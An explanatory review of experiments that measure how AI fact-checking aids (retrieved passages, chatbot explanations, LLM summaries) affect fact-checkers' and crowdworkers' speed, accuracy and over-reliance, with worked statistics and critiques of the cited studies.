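# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI fact-checking tools: time, accuracy and trust

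## How fact-checkers work and what a study of their tools measures

Fact-checking is a branch of journalism in which people test public claims against evidence and publish what they find. It began with politicians' statements and later expanded to social media posts, photographs and video. Publishers also employ staff to check their own articles before publication, but the studies discussed here mostly concern the checking of claims that other people have already made in public. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). It found that 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Teams that small can check only a fraction of the doubtful claims in circulation, which is the main argument for giving them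 AI tools.

Most fact-checkers expect a human-in-the-loop arrangement, where software finds or drafts something and a person decides, though an AI fact-checking tool could in principle work alone. The tool's usefulness then depends on how well people do with it, which researchers can learn only by watching them use it.

### The steps of a check

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. They followed earlier researchers in dividing the job into choosing a claim, looking for evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing up the result.

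Fact-checkers find claims in trending posts and in tips from readers, sometimes from private messaging groups that outsiders cannot monitor. An editor weighs public interest, urgency and possible harm, and asks whether evidence could settle the matter. It also helps to find out whether a colleague elsewhere has already checked the claim. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, asked nine Central European fact-checkers about avoiding duplicate work and monitoring online platforms. Some earlier studies describe monitoring as the hardest part of the job, although AI researchers have given it little attention.

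The interviewees in *Show Me the Work* regarded the search for evidence as the core of the task. They wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, the original recording or the person who made the claim. A checker working on migration figures goes to the migration authority rather than a newspaper, because the newspaper has already interpreted the figures. The checker also has to assess the source. One Polish director described checking whether a dataset covers the right period, whether its method is sound and whether anyone has published criticism of it. If no document answers the question, the checker calls an expert.

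Fact-checkers then decide on a verdict. They found it hard to explain how they do this, and several spoke of instinct. The decision rarely rests with one person. At one Polish organisation, everybody on the team has to agree before an article is published, and an American journalist recalled repeating a check about seven times as a story went through its drafts. Many organisations publish a label such as "true", "false" or "half-true". Others, including Full Fact in Britain, write a sentence or two, because most misleading claims contain something accurate.

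The write-up has to let a reader repeat the check, so it links to the sources, names the tools and sets out the steps in a logical order, even if the fact-checker didn't work in that order.

Experiments rarely cover the whole process. They usually give participants a claim someone else has chosen and stop timing at the verdict, so they measure only the two middle steps. A tool that halves the time in such an experiment has not halved the total time needed to publish a fact-check.

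### Where AI tools come in

Three kinds of help matter for the experiments, and they differ in how much they leave to the fact-checker. A retrieval tool finds and shows source passages but gives no verdict, so the checker still reads and judges. A summary tool condenses sources into a shorter text, which replaces some of the reading. An explanation is model-written text that argues for a verdict, so the checker starts from a judgement the model has already made. A chatbot may do all three in a single answer, which makes it hard to tell which part helped.

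Fact-checking organisations have adopted AI quickly. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their workflows by the end of 2025, and the share using no AI had fallen from 20% to 5.1% in a year. The most common use was research and information gathering, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%. Only 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Most organisations (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to lead. These percentages count organisations, so they do not measure how many claims are checked with AI tools or how much of the work the tools do.

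Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations between October 2023 and January 2024. Some had models transcribe recordings or condense their research notes. One had a model write search queries in languages the checker did not speak, which would otherwise have taken hours. Another fed a model the top 200 headlines from websites known for false stories and received a digest every six hours. Editors used models to tidy dense prose and catch misspelled names. All participants insisted on human review of the model's output.

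Because that review takes time, a tool may not speed up checking. The net saving is the time the tool saves on searching and reading, minus the time it takes to read and verify its output. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants thought finding the answer directly was just as quick as using a chatbot, since the checker would go back over the chatbot's answer anyway. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) presents a system in which an expert and a model work through a claim together. Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers in the field rated how useful human-AI collaboration is for speeding up professional work, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 5. They said the model's mistakes made experts correct basic errors when they should have been building on its analysis. Ratings from five people give only a rough impression, and neither the ratings nor the interviews measured how long checking took.

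Fact-checkers' requests for AI tools reflect their need to verify. Eight of the ten interviewees in *Show Me the Work* wanted a tool to name the sources behind its verdict so that they could open them. They also wanted to know which passage or video frame had counted towards the verdict, which search terms the system had used, and what it had failed to find. Interviewees disliked confidence scores given without explanation. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another would have welcomed a score that came with its reason, for instance that the key report was by a scientist with a record of retractions. In *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, Dierickx and Lindén (2023) found similar views among fourteen fact-checkers and three newsroom managers in Northern and Western Europe, whose main requirements were a transparent process and a human in the loop.

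Models have improved a great deal since most of these conversations, so complaints about chatbots inventing facts in 2023 may exaggerate the problem today, but fact-checkers still reported it in 2025. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professionals whose organisations work in 41 countries. These checkers treated language models as assistants in a process led by people, and reported invented content, sources they could not trace and uneven performance across languages. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, according to the same researchers' *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026).

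### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Developers usually evaluate fact-checking systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of claims with known answers. The score is the share of claims that the system gets right, or some refinement of that share. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), for example, gave models fixed packets of evidence for claims from AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real-world claims, and recorded the outcome for each claim. Fixing the evidence makes the comparison between models fair, but it also removes the search for evidence, which professional fact-checkers call the core of their work.

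Benchmarks also test tools on old claims. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants, who builds AI for fact-checkers, pointed out that by the time a claim is used in an academic test, the web is full of material refuting it. There may have been none when the claim first appeared.

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only how often the tool is right, whereas the outcome of a check depends on what the person does with each answer. Two participants in the same interviews said that 90% accuracy is too low for their profession. Whether it is too low in practice depends on whether fact-checkers notice the one answer in ten that is wrong, and on how much time they spend doubting the other nine. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but its score doesn't measure how people will handle those that remain.

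The same output can also affect different people differently, and benchmarks for models cannot reveal these effects. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. In another experiment they cite, explanations that highlighted influential words or showed similar examples made laypeople more likely to follow the system when it was wrong.

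### The basic experiment

To measure how a tool affects people, researchers randomly assign participants to an assisted arm with the tool or a control arm without it. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who avoid it. They may be faster readers, for example, or more careless. Both arms check the same claims because one claim may take a minute and another an hour. Software records when participants first see each claim and when they submit a verdict. The researchers score each verdict against a reference label, the answer they treat as correct.

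Participants in the control arm need some ordinary way of working, such as a search engine. If they have nothing, the experiment shows only that evidence is better than guesswork. Reference labels are also less reliable than they look. Warren and colleagues describe how dataset builders merge verdicts like "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into a single label, "not enough information", and often drop claims from organisations that publish no labels. The remaining claims are more clear-cut than a fact-checker's ordinary workload, and a participant who recognises that a claim is half right may be marked wrong.

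Researchers must also decide how many conditions each person sees. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one, so what people learn with the tool cannot affect how they work without it. This design needs a large sample because people differ widely in speed and skill, which makes the effect of the tool harder to detect. In a within-subjects design, each person sees every condition, so researchers can compare each person's results with their own. If people's average times with and without the tool have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, 40 participants who see both conditions give as precise an estimate of the time difference as 200 split evenly between two groups. But participants who see every condition tire, improve with practice and carry habits from one condition to the next, so researchers vary the order. Researchers must also use different claims in each condition,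 because nobody can check the same claim afresh twice, and rotate them across participants so that every claim is checked both with and without the tool.

### The measures

The international standard for usability, which Dierickx and Lindén cite, covers effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Studies of fact-checking tools measure effectiveness as accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. They measure efficiency as time per claim, the minutes from first seeing a claim to submitting a verdict. Instead of satisfaction, researchers more often ask about confidence and trust.

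Confidence is how sure a person feels about a particular verdict, and it can rise without any gain in accuracy. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues about being half sure that an image was AI-generated and feeling surer once a detection tool agreed. If the tool was wrong, that extra confidence did harm. Trust is a person's attitude to the tool, which studies usually measure by questionnaire. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article full of statistics and found that trust grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI contradicted itself. Reliance is whether people follow the tool in practice, and someone who reports distrust on a questionnaire can still accept every answer it gives.

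Measuring reliance takes care because a person who agrees with the tool may have reached the same verdict independently. Some experiments therefore collect a verdict before showing the tool's answer and count how often people change their minds. Others compare the two arms claim by claim. Researchers using either method first separate the claims the tool gets right from those it gets wrong. The example below uses invented numbers for an assisted arm that gave 100 verdicts with a tool that is right 80% of the time.

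| | Person right | Person wrong | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80) | 72: sound use of the tool | 8: possible under-reliance | 72 of 80, or 90% |
| Tool wrong (20) | 6: error caught | 14: possible over-reliance | 6 of 20, or 30% |

Conditional accuracy is human accuracy computed separately for each row of the table. Under-reliance means failing to use the tool when it is right. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. The table labels 14 verdicts "possible" over-reliance because some of them would have been wrong even without the tool, and only the control arm can show how many.

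If the control arm, on the same claims, scores 75% where the tool is right and 60% where it is wrong, its overall accuracy is 72%, against 78% in the assisted arm. The tool has helped on average, but it has halved people's accuracy on the claims it gets wrong, from 60% to 30%. The average also depends on the mix of claims. If the tool were wrong on 40% of them and people behaved as before, the assisted arm would score 66% and the control arm 69%. In this example the two arms break even when the tool is wrong on a third of the claims. An experimenter who picks many claims that the tool gets wrong, in order to study over-reliance, can therefore make a useful tool look harmful. Readers can use the conditional accuracies to estimate overall accuracy for another mix, but only roughly, because people may grow warier of a tool that errs more often.

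Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The invented team does not achieve this, because its score of 78% beats the unaided person's but falls short of the 80% the tool would have scored by itself. If people had caught ten of the tool's twenty errors instead of six, the team would have scored 82%.

### Two claims that must both hold

Whether AI help makes checking faster without making it less accurate comes down to a pair of statements about the same people and the same claims:

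1. Average time per claim is lower in the assisted arm than in the control arm.
2. Accuracy in the assisted arm is not lower than in the control arm by more than a stated amount.

The stated amount is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy that researchers will accept. They must set it before the study begins, or they could choose one that their results happen to satisfy. If the margin is three percentage points and the control arm's accuracy is 72%, the assisted arm's accuracy must be above 69% by more than chance could explain. Reporting no significant difference in accuracy between the arms is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real loss.

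Each statement is easy to satisfy on its own. People can save time by accepting answers they have not read, or protect their accuracy by rechecking everything, though then the tool saves no time. Even both statements together can be satisfied without any checking. A participant who accepted every verdict of the invented tool unread would finish each claim in seconds and score 80%, well above the control arm. The second row of the table would reveal this, because that participant's accuracy on the claims the tool gets wrong would be zero.

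## Retrieved passages compared with chatbot explanations

Comparing retrieved passages with chatbot explanations is a fairly direct test of whether saving reading time reduces accuracy. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with paid online participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Researchers had already encountered parts of the same problem with tools that predate chatbots.

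### Two earlier experiments

In *Believe it or not* (2018), Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues built a system that found news articles about a claim and predicted whether each headline supported or denied it. It then weighed the sources by reputation and predicted whether the claim was true. Both kinds of prediction were right about 70% of the time. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and all judged the same five claims.

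In the first experiment, 113 people saw the headlines and their sources, and about half of them also saw the system's prediction for each headline. For two of the five claims, those predictions happened to be wrong for 80% and 90% of the articles. One of these claims was a false report that the golfer Tiger Woods had been suspended for failing a drug test and was still serving the suspension. The training data contained many articles supporting an unrelated claim about Woods, so the system associated his name with support. Wrong headline predictions moved people away from the right answer somewhat more than correct ones moved them towards it, and only the effect of the wrong predictions was statistically significant.

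In a second experiment, 109 people staked up to 20 points on each verdict in proportion to their confidence. Some could move sliders to correct the system's predictions and watch its verdict change. People with sliders averaged 1.7 points more per claim than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They tended to do better where the system was less accurate, but a few did worse where it was already right. Nguyen and colleagues did not report time as an outcome. With only five claims, the results also depend heavily on which five they drew.

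Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) measured both time and accuracy in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*. Their main tool was a brief that split a claim into about three questions and answered each from the web, without giving a verdict. For a claim that the University of Wisconsin-Madison "basically invented" Social Security, the brief explained what social security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who designed it. Mechanical Turk workers checked 500 claims, with or without a brief, using a search bar that excluded fact-checking websites. The researchers scored their verdicts against those of professionals. The question-and-answer briefs raised accuracy by 10% and cut average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate students who volunteered to check 100 of the claims were 4% more accurate with briefs and took about 20% less time. A single relevant passage from Wikipedia did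 not make the crowdworkers more accurate than the search bar alone.

The briefs appear to save time and improve accuracy, but the people who wrote the best ones had first read a professional's published check of the same claim, which a working tool would not have. Those briefs therefore already included the questions a professional thought to ask. Briefs written by a model helped less. The briefs also made people more confident. About 45% of crowdworkers who had a human-written brief never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it.

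### Eighty people, two hundred claims

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They assigned 16 to each of five conditions and gave everyone 20 claims. That makes 1,600 judgements, although the paper prints 1,500. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote statements based on Wikipedia and tried to fool the people who would check them. Half of the 200 claims were true, and each took at least two separate sentences of Wikipedia to settle. One read: "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." (It is true.)

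The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval system had ranked as most relevant, averaging 188 words each. The first paragraph was already open, and participants could click to open the others. The third group saw the claim with a short explanation from GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, which concluded that the claim was true or false. The fourth saw two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation, with citations linking the two. The instructions discouraged everyone from searching the web.

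GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that the passage readers saw, so comparing the two groups tests the effect of how the evidence was presented. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them. Both groups were at a disadvantage when the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence. In those cases, the explanations were right only 67.6% of the time, and people who read the passages also did worse.

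People with no evidence were right 59% of the time, not much better than chance. Accuracy rose to 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with chatbot explanations. Passage readers took 2.53 minutes per claim, while explanation readers took 1.01 minutes, 60% less. The comparison between these two groups is the relevant one for professionals. But even the passage readers had an easier job than a fact-checker. They did not have to write a query or decide which website to believe, so their 2.53 minutes were mostly reading time.

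The time saving is too large to be explained by chance, but the evidence that accuracy did not fall is weaker. With 16 people in each group, the published averages and spreads are consistent with explanations making people anywhere from about seven percentage points less accurate than passages did to about nine points more accurate. If Si and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of three points, their results would not have met it.

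### When the explanation is wrong

The two averages are close because two large differences nearly cancel. Si and colleagues split the claims by whether the one-sided explanation was right, and used the same split for every group, including people who never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
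| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Some of the drop between the columns is not due to reliance, because people who saw only the claim also did worse in the right-hand column. The claims GPT-3.5 got wrong were probably harder for everyone. But accuracy on these claims fell to 35% among people who read the explanations, 14 points below people who had no help, which is a clear case of over-reliance.

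Participants did not slow down when the explanation was wrong. When asked how they had decided, many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed it contradicting itself, a clue that is missing when the error is coherent. In one case, GPT-3.5 labelled a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that supported it.

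People also overruled correct explanations, usually because of a guess or something they thought they knew. One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered hearing about a music room for well-behaved inmates, but this was false. For every 100 claims, people who read explanations corrected roughly 8 of the tool's 22 errors and wrongly overruled about 10 of its 78 correct answers. Copying every verdict would have been slightly more accurate, at 78%. People with explanations were faster than people with passages, but they did not achieve complementarity, where a person and a model are more accurate together than either is alone.

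### Showing both sides, or showing everything

Two-sided explanations were meant to make people weigh the arguments. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided text was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right, because people had to choose between two fluent arguments and GPT-3.5 could make a plausible case for a falsehood. One claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins third in major league history. The supporting text repeated the ranking as fact, while the refuting text correctly put him fifth. Many participants chose the side that sounded stronger. In about a quarter of the responses that Si and colleagues analysed, both texts reached the same conclusion, despite instructions to disagree, and participants adopted it. At the tool's actual error rate, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with passages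 alone.

Combining passages with an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than passages alone, which eliminated the time saved by using explanations alone. Si and colleagues concluded that the combination offered no benefit over passages, but their data don't support so firm a conclusion. Accuracy was higher than with passages alone when the explanation was right and lower when it was wrong, and neither difference was significant. Weighted by how often each case occurred, accuracy with the combination was about 77%, the highest of the five conditions. With so few participants, both this result and the absence of a clear benefit may be due to chance.

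Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. People with no evidence had appropriately low confidence throughout. In the other groups, average confidence was above 0.6 even for wrong verdicts. Explanation readers were less confident than passage readers, whether they were right or wrong, yet they followed most of the wrong explanations. An editor who asked them to flag the verdicts they doubted would have missed many of the errors.

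### How accurate does the tool have to be?

The break-even point for the invented tool described earlier came from a simple formula, which also works for explanations and passages. If *a* is the share of claims the tool gets right, then:

overall accuracy = *a* × accuracy when the tool is right + (1 − *a*) × accuracy when it is wrong

For explanations this gives 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*), and for passages 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*). Explanations score 8 points higher than passages on claims the tool gets right and 19 points lower on claims it gets wrong. They score higher overall when 0.08*a* is greater than 0.19(1 − *a*), or when *a* exceeds 0.19 ÷ 0.27, about 70%. Explanations would yield 61% and passages 66.5% with a tool that is right half the time, compared with 82% and 76.5% with one that is right 90% of the time.

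The 70% break-even is a rough figure. The 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points, and if the true gain were 4 points, the break-even would be 83%. The break-even also depends on why *a* changes. The calculation applies when the mix of claims changes, for example towards the kind that GPT-3.5 got wrong, which would also lower passage readers' scores. If a better model explained the same claims, passage readers would stay at 73%, since they never saw its output, and explanations would need a model that was right about 73% of the time to break even.

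Both versions assume that people treat each answer the same way however accurate the tool is, but there is good reason to doubt this. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) measured how far people moved towards a classifier's answer and away from the truth. People moved further when the classifier was more accurate, and its accuracy mattered more than how faithfully its explanations reflected its workings. A more accurate tool may therefore make each remaining error harder to catch.

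Telling people how accurate a system is also changes how much they rely on it. Participants in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), who were trying to spot deception, followed the machine less when the researchers stated a lower accuracy. Even a stated accuracy of 50% made them follow it more than no statement did, but this effect almost vanished when the researchers explained the figure as a frequency. In another lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who knew how accurate their AI adviser was relied less on a poor one and avoided the losses it caused to others. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that experience also mattered, and that correcting the system on the first claim had taught some participants to doubt it on the second, whether or not they touched the sliders again.

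The assumption fails where people know the tool's accuracy or can discover it. It may hold better in a short experiment where they don't know it and can't find out. If a tool were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did with GPT-3.5, they would score 84%. Out of 100 claims, they would overrule about 12 of the tool's 95 correct answers and catch fewer than 2 of its 5 errors. If they came to trust it completely, they would score 95% but catch no errors. For a very accurate tool, the formula with fixed behaviour probably understates overall accuracy and overstates how many errors people will catch.

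Conditional accuracies from one task also cannot be applied to another. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, but from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. Both the tasks and the participants differed, so expertise may not explain the smaller drop among professionals.

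### Sources, explanations and contradictions

GPT-3.5 is long superseded. A current model given the right paragraphs would very probably exceed 70% on claims like these, so the 78% is only of historical interest. The question of how people respond to a wrong answer will stay relevant longer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) returned to it in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using text from GPT-4o, a later model from the same company.

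The participants were 308 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each was given eight yes-or-no questions of the kind found in books of surprising facts, along with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong, and they did not learn afterwards which ones were right. Theta's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

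| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy where Theta was right | Accuracy where Theta was wrong | Minutes per question (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

The very low scores in the third column partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked ones that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones even when Theta gave no reasons. The gap between the 17.2% here and the 35% that Si and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that newer text misleads people more. Comparisons within the table are sounder. Whether Theta was right or wrong, explanations made people follow it more and raised their confidence by more than half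 a point on a seven-point scale. Links helped people in both cases.

The explanations and links here are not exactly equivalent to the earlier study's explanations and passages, because everyone here saw a verdict. But the formula shows explanations alone and links alone breaking even when Theta is right about 75% of the time, which is close to the earlier figure. Adding an explanation to the links helps once Theta is right about 57% of the time. Participants did better in both columns when an explanation came with links than when it did not, but they took between 13 and 23 seconds longer per question. The study cannot show whether Theta saved any time, because it had no control arm that worked without an AI.

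Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. Careful people may be more inclined to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The links were also better than many that chatbots have supplied, since all of them worked and most led to accurate, relevant pages.

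Contradictions helped people here, as they had in the earlier experiment. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. An explanation from Theta, for example, put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two-thirds but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People were right 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. But they did not insert the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Readers would also see fewer of these warning signs from a model that contradicted itself less often.

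Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, to answer questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in 33. It was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant still agreed with it in 9. Follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong" changed only 3 of 47 answers. The sample is tiny, but participants could question the chatbot, unlike those in the larger experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that participants often accepted wrong suggestions. On questions where the AI had low confidence, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

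### Does easy access to evidence solve the problem?

Passages can also help people check an AI's own output, and the tool may show this evidence without a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Prolific participants to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife. Of these facts, 30% were wrong. One group had the whole article, one had three retrieved paragraphs, and one had an explanation written by a second AI.

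Average times were 45.8, 33.0 and 25.4 seconds per answer, counting only correct judgements. Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, with no significant difference between the groups. However, the explanation group accepted far more of the answers. Calculations from the published averages suggest that they caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with about 81% for people who read the three paragraphs. These figures put the break-even near 74%. Explanations took 23% less time than passages, compared with 60% less in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that people had three paragraphs to read instead of ten. If so, a more selective retrieval tool could save much of the time that explanations do.

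In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to look at the evidence behind AI verdicts. Their 208 Prolific participants saw claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Almost everyone opened at least one document. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The study found no significant difference in reliance between participants with and without explanations.

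This is the best evidence so far against the view that explanations necessarily cause over-reliance, but it does not overturn the earlier results. People who read explanations of the verdict accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% in the group without explanations. The 4-point gap could be due to chance, but it is about as large as the increase Kim and colleagues found when they added an explanation to a bare wrong answer. The task was also different, because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so they could reject a doubtful verdict without having to find the right one. Warren and colleagues had first asked a few testers for a true-or-false answer, but dropped that question because the testers tended to read the documents and ignore the AI.

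Explanations still replaced some of the reading. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

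## AI summaries compared with full web pages

A summary tool shortens the evidence but leaves the verdict to the reader, so it might save time without the over-reliance that explanations can cause. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 paid US participants from Prolific in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*. Half could open full web pages and half could open summaries of the same pages. The results suggest a modest time saving but leave open whether accuracy suffered.

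### What the participants saw

The 120 claims came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, whose ratings served as the reference labels. PolitiFact uses six levels, from lowest to highest: Pants on Fire, False, Mostly False, Half True, Mostly True and True. There were 20 claims at each level, all from 2022. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues had already used the same claims in an experiment where people searched for evidence themselves (*Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, 2024). Roitero and colleagues searched in advance and made sure that Bing returned at least ten pages for each claim.

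Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the summaries. The researchers gave it the claim and one page at a time, and told it to describe the document and then list at least five points from it, concentrating on those related to the claim. In the general instructions, they also asked for answers that were accurate and "positive in nature". The second requirement is a poor fit for a summary of evidence against a politician's statement.

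One claim was that opposition to a fully elected Chicago Board of Education is in the "super minority". A news page about it opened with two rival proposals before the state legislature, one for a fully elected board and one for a "hybrid" board on which the mayor would still appoint most members. The model's summary opened with the overwhelming support for an elected board in polls and referendums. It then covered the 150-year history of mayoral appointment, the lack of agreement among researchers about which system works better, and the fact that over 90% of American school districts elect their boards.

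Each participant judged one claim from every level, plus two test questions, one clearly true and one clearly false. The screen showed the claim above a list of page titles and short extracts, laid out like search results. Clicking a title opened the full page in one arm and the summary in the other. Participants then rated the claim on PolitiFact's scale and reported how useful the evidence was and how much they had relied on it. Five people judged each claim, which gave 600 scored judgments per arm.

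### How much time the summaries saved

The 600 judgments took 23.67 hours with full pages and 20.50 hours with summaries, 13% less. Average time per claim fell from 142 seconds to 123. Participants in both arms sped up as they went along, and the summary arm was faster at every position in the sequence except the second.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, explanations cut time by 60% compared with passages. Summaries probably saved less time because they shorten only the reading. People still had to understand the claim, pick a link, weigh the evidence and answer the questions. Few people read a long web page to the end anyway.

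Roitero and colleagues also compared how many judgments each format produced in the same amount of time. For each claim, they added up the time that the five people with full pages had spent, then counted how many summary judgments fit into that time. The summaries yielded 15% more judgments, which is the 13% saving expressed another way, since 23.67 divided by 20.50 is about 1.15. The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that people with summaries completed "nearly double" the number of judgments in the same time. That would require summaries to cut the time per claim by nearly half, and none of the results show a reduction close to that. The paper also lists the costs of the two arms as £171.60 and £148.63, but these should be in dollars because they are hours multiplied by an hourly wage in dollars.

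The equal-time analysis adds no new information about accuracy. It gives 31.2% for full pages and 30.8% for summaries, the same as the two complete arms. In a second version, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of full-page judgments that fitted into the summary arm's 20.50 hours. The average accuracy of these samples is bound to be close to that of the whole full-page arm.

Even the time saving is less certain than its reported statistical significance suggests. In the researchers' regression, the type of evidence accounts for only 0.36% of the variation in time. An effect of that size would have a p-value of about 0.02 if the 1,200 judgments were independent, but they came from 200 people, and someone who reads slowly tends to be slow on every claim. A correlation of just 0.1 between times from the same person would raise the p-value to about 0.06. Shorter texts very likely save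 some time, but 13% is a rough estimate.

### Accuracy in the two arms

Two of the measures in the table below are based on how many levels separate a participant's rating from PolitiFact's. Calling a False claim Half True, for example, is an error of two levels. The average error weights every level equally, while the average squared error gives large errors more weight, counting an error of four levels sixteen times as much as an error of one. The table also groups the six levels into a false half and a true half, using the counts Roitero and colleagues published for every combination of ratings.

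| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level right | 187 of 600 (31.2%) | 185 of 600 (30.8%) |
| Right half of the scale | 418 of 600 (69.7%) | 420 of 600 (70.0%) |
| Average error, in levels | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Average squared error | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Most common of five ratings, exact level right | 51 of 120 (42%) | 46 of 120 (38%) |
| Most common of five ratings, right half | 95 of 120 (79%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |

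The overall differences are small and point in both directions, but similar totals can hide larger differences, as the experiment by Si and colleagues showed. Here, people with summaries got 26 of 100 Pants on Fire judgments right, compared with 14 for people with full pages. (The paper's error table prints 24 instead of 14, which does not fit its total.) On Mostly True claims, people with summaries did worse, with 40 right compared with 51. With six levels to compare, differences like these could easily arise by chance.

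Participants with summaries also agreed with one another more, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was low in both arms, but it was higher with summaries overall and at every level except Pants on Fire. Roitero and colleagues take this as a sign that summaries help people interpret the evidence consistently. La Barbera and colleagues caution that people can agree on a wrong answer. In their own experiment, participants who agreed more with one another also agreed more with the experts, but in the summary experiment agreement rose without an improvement in accuracy. Five people who read the same incomplete summary may all make the same mistake, and taking their most common rating won't correct it.

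### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Roitero and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy or error, and concluded that summaries preserve the information people need. At one point they call the result an "equivalence", which the test they used cannot establish.

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if AI summaries and full web pages gave the same accuracy. If the data would be very surprising, the researcher rejects that assumption. If not, the two formats may really give the same accuracy, or the study may be too small to tell them apart. The result is non-significant in both cases, and a researcher could get it for almost any pair of tools by recruiting few enough people.

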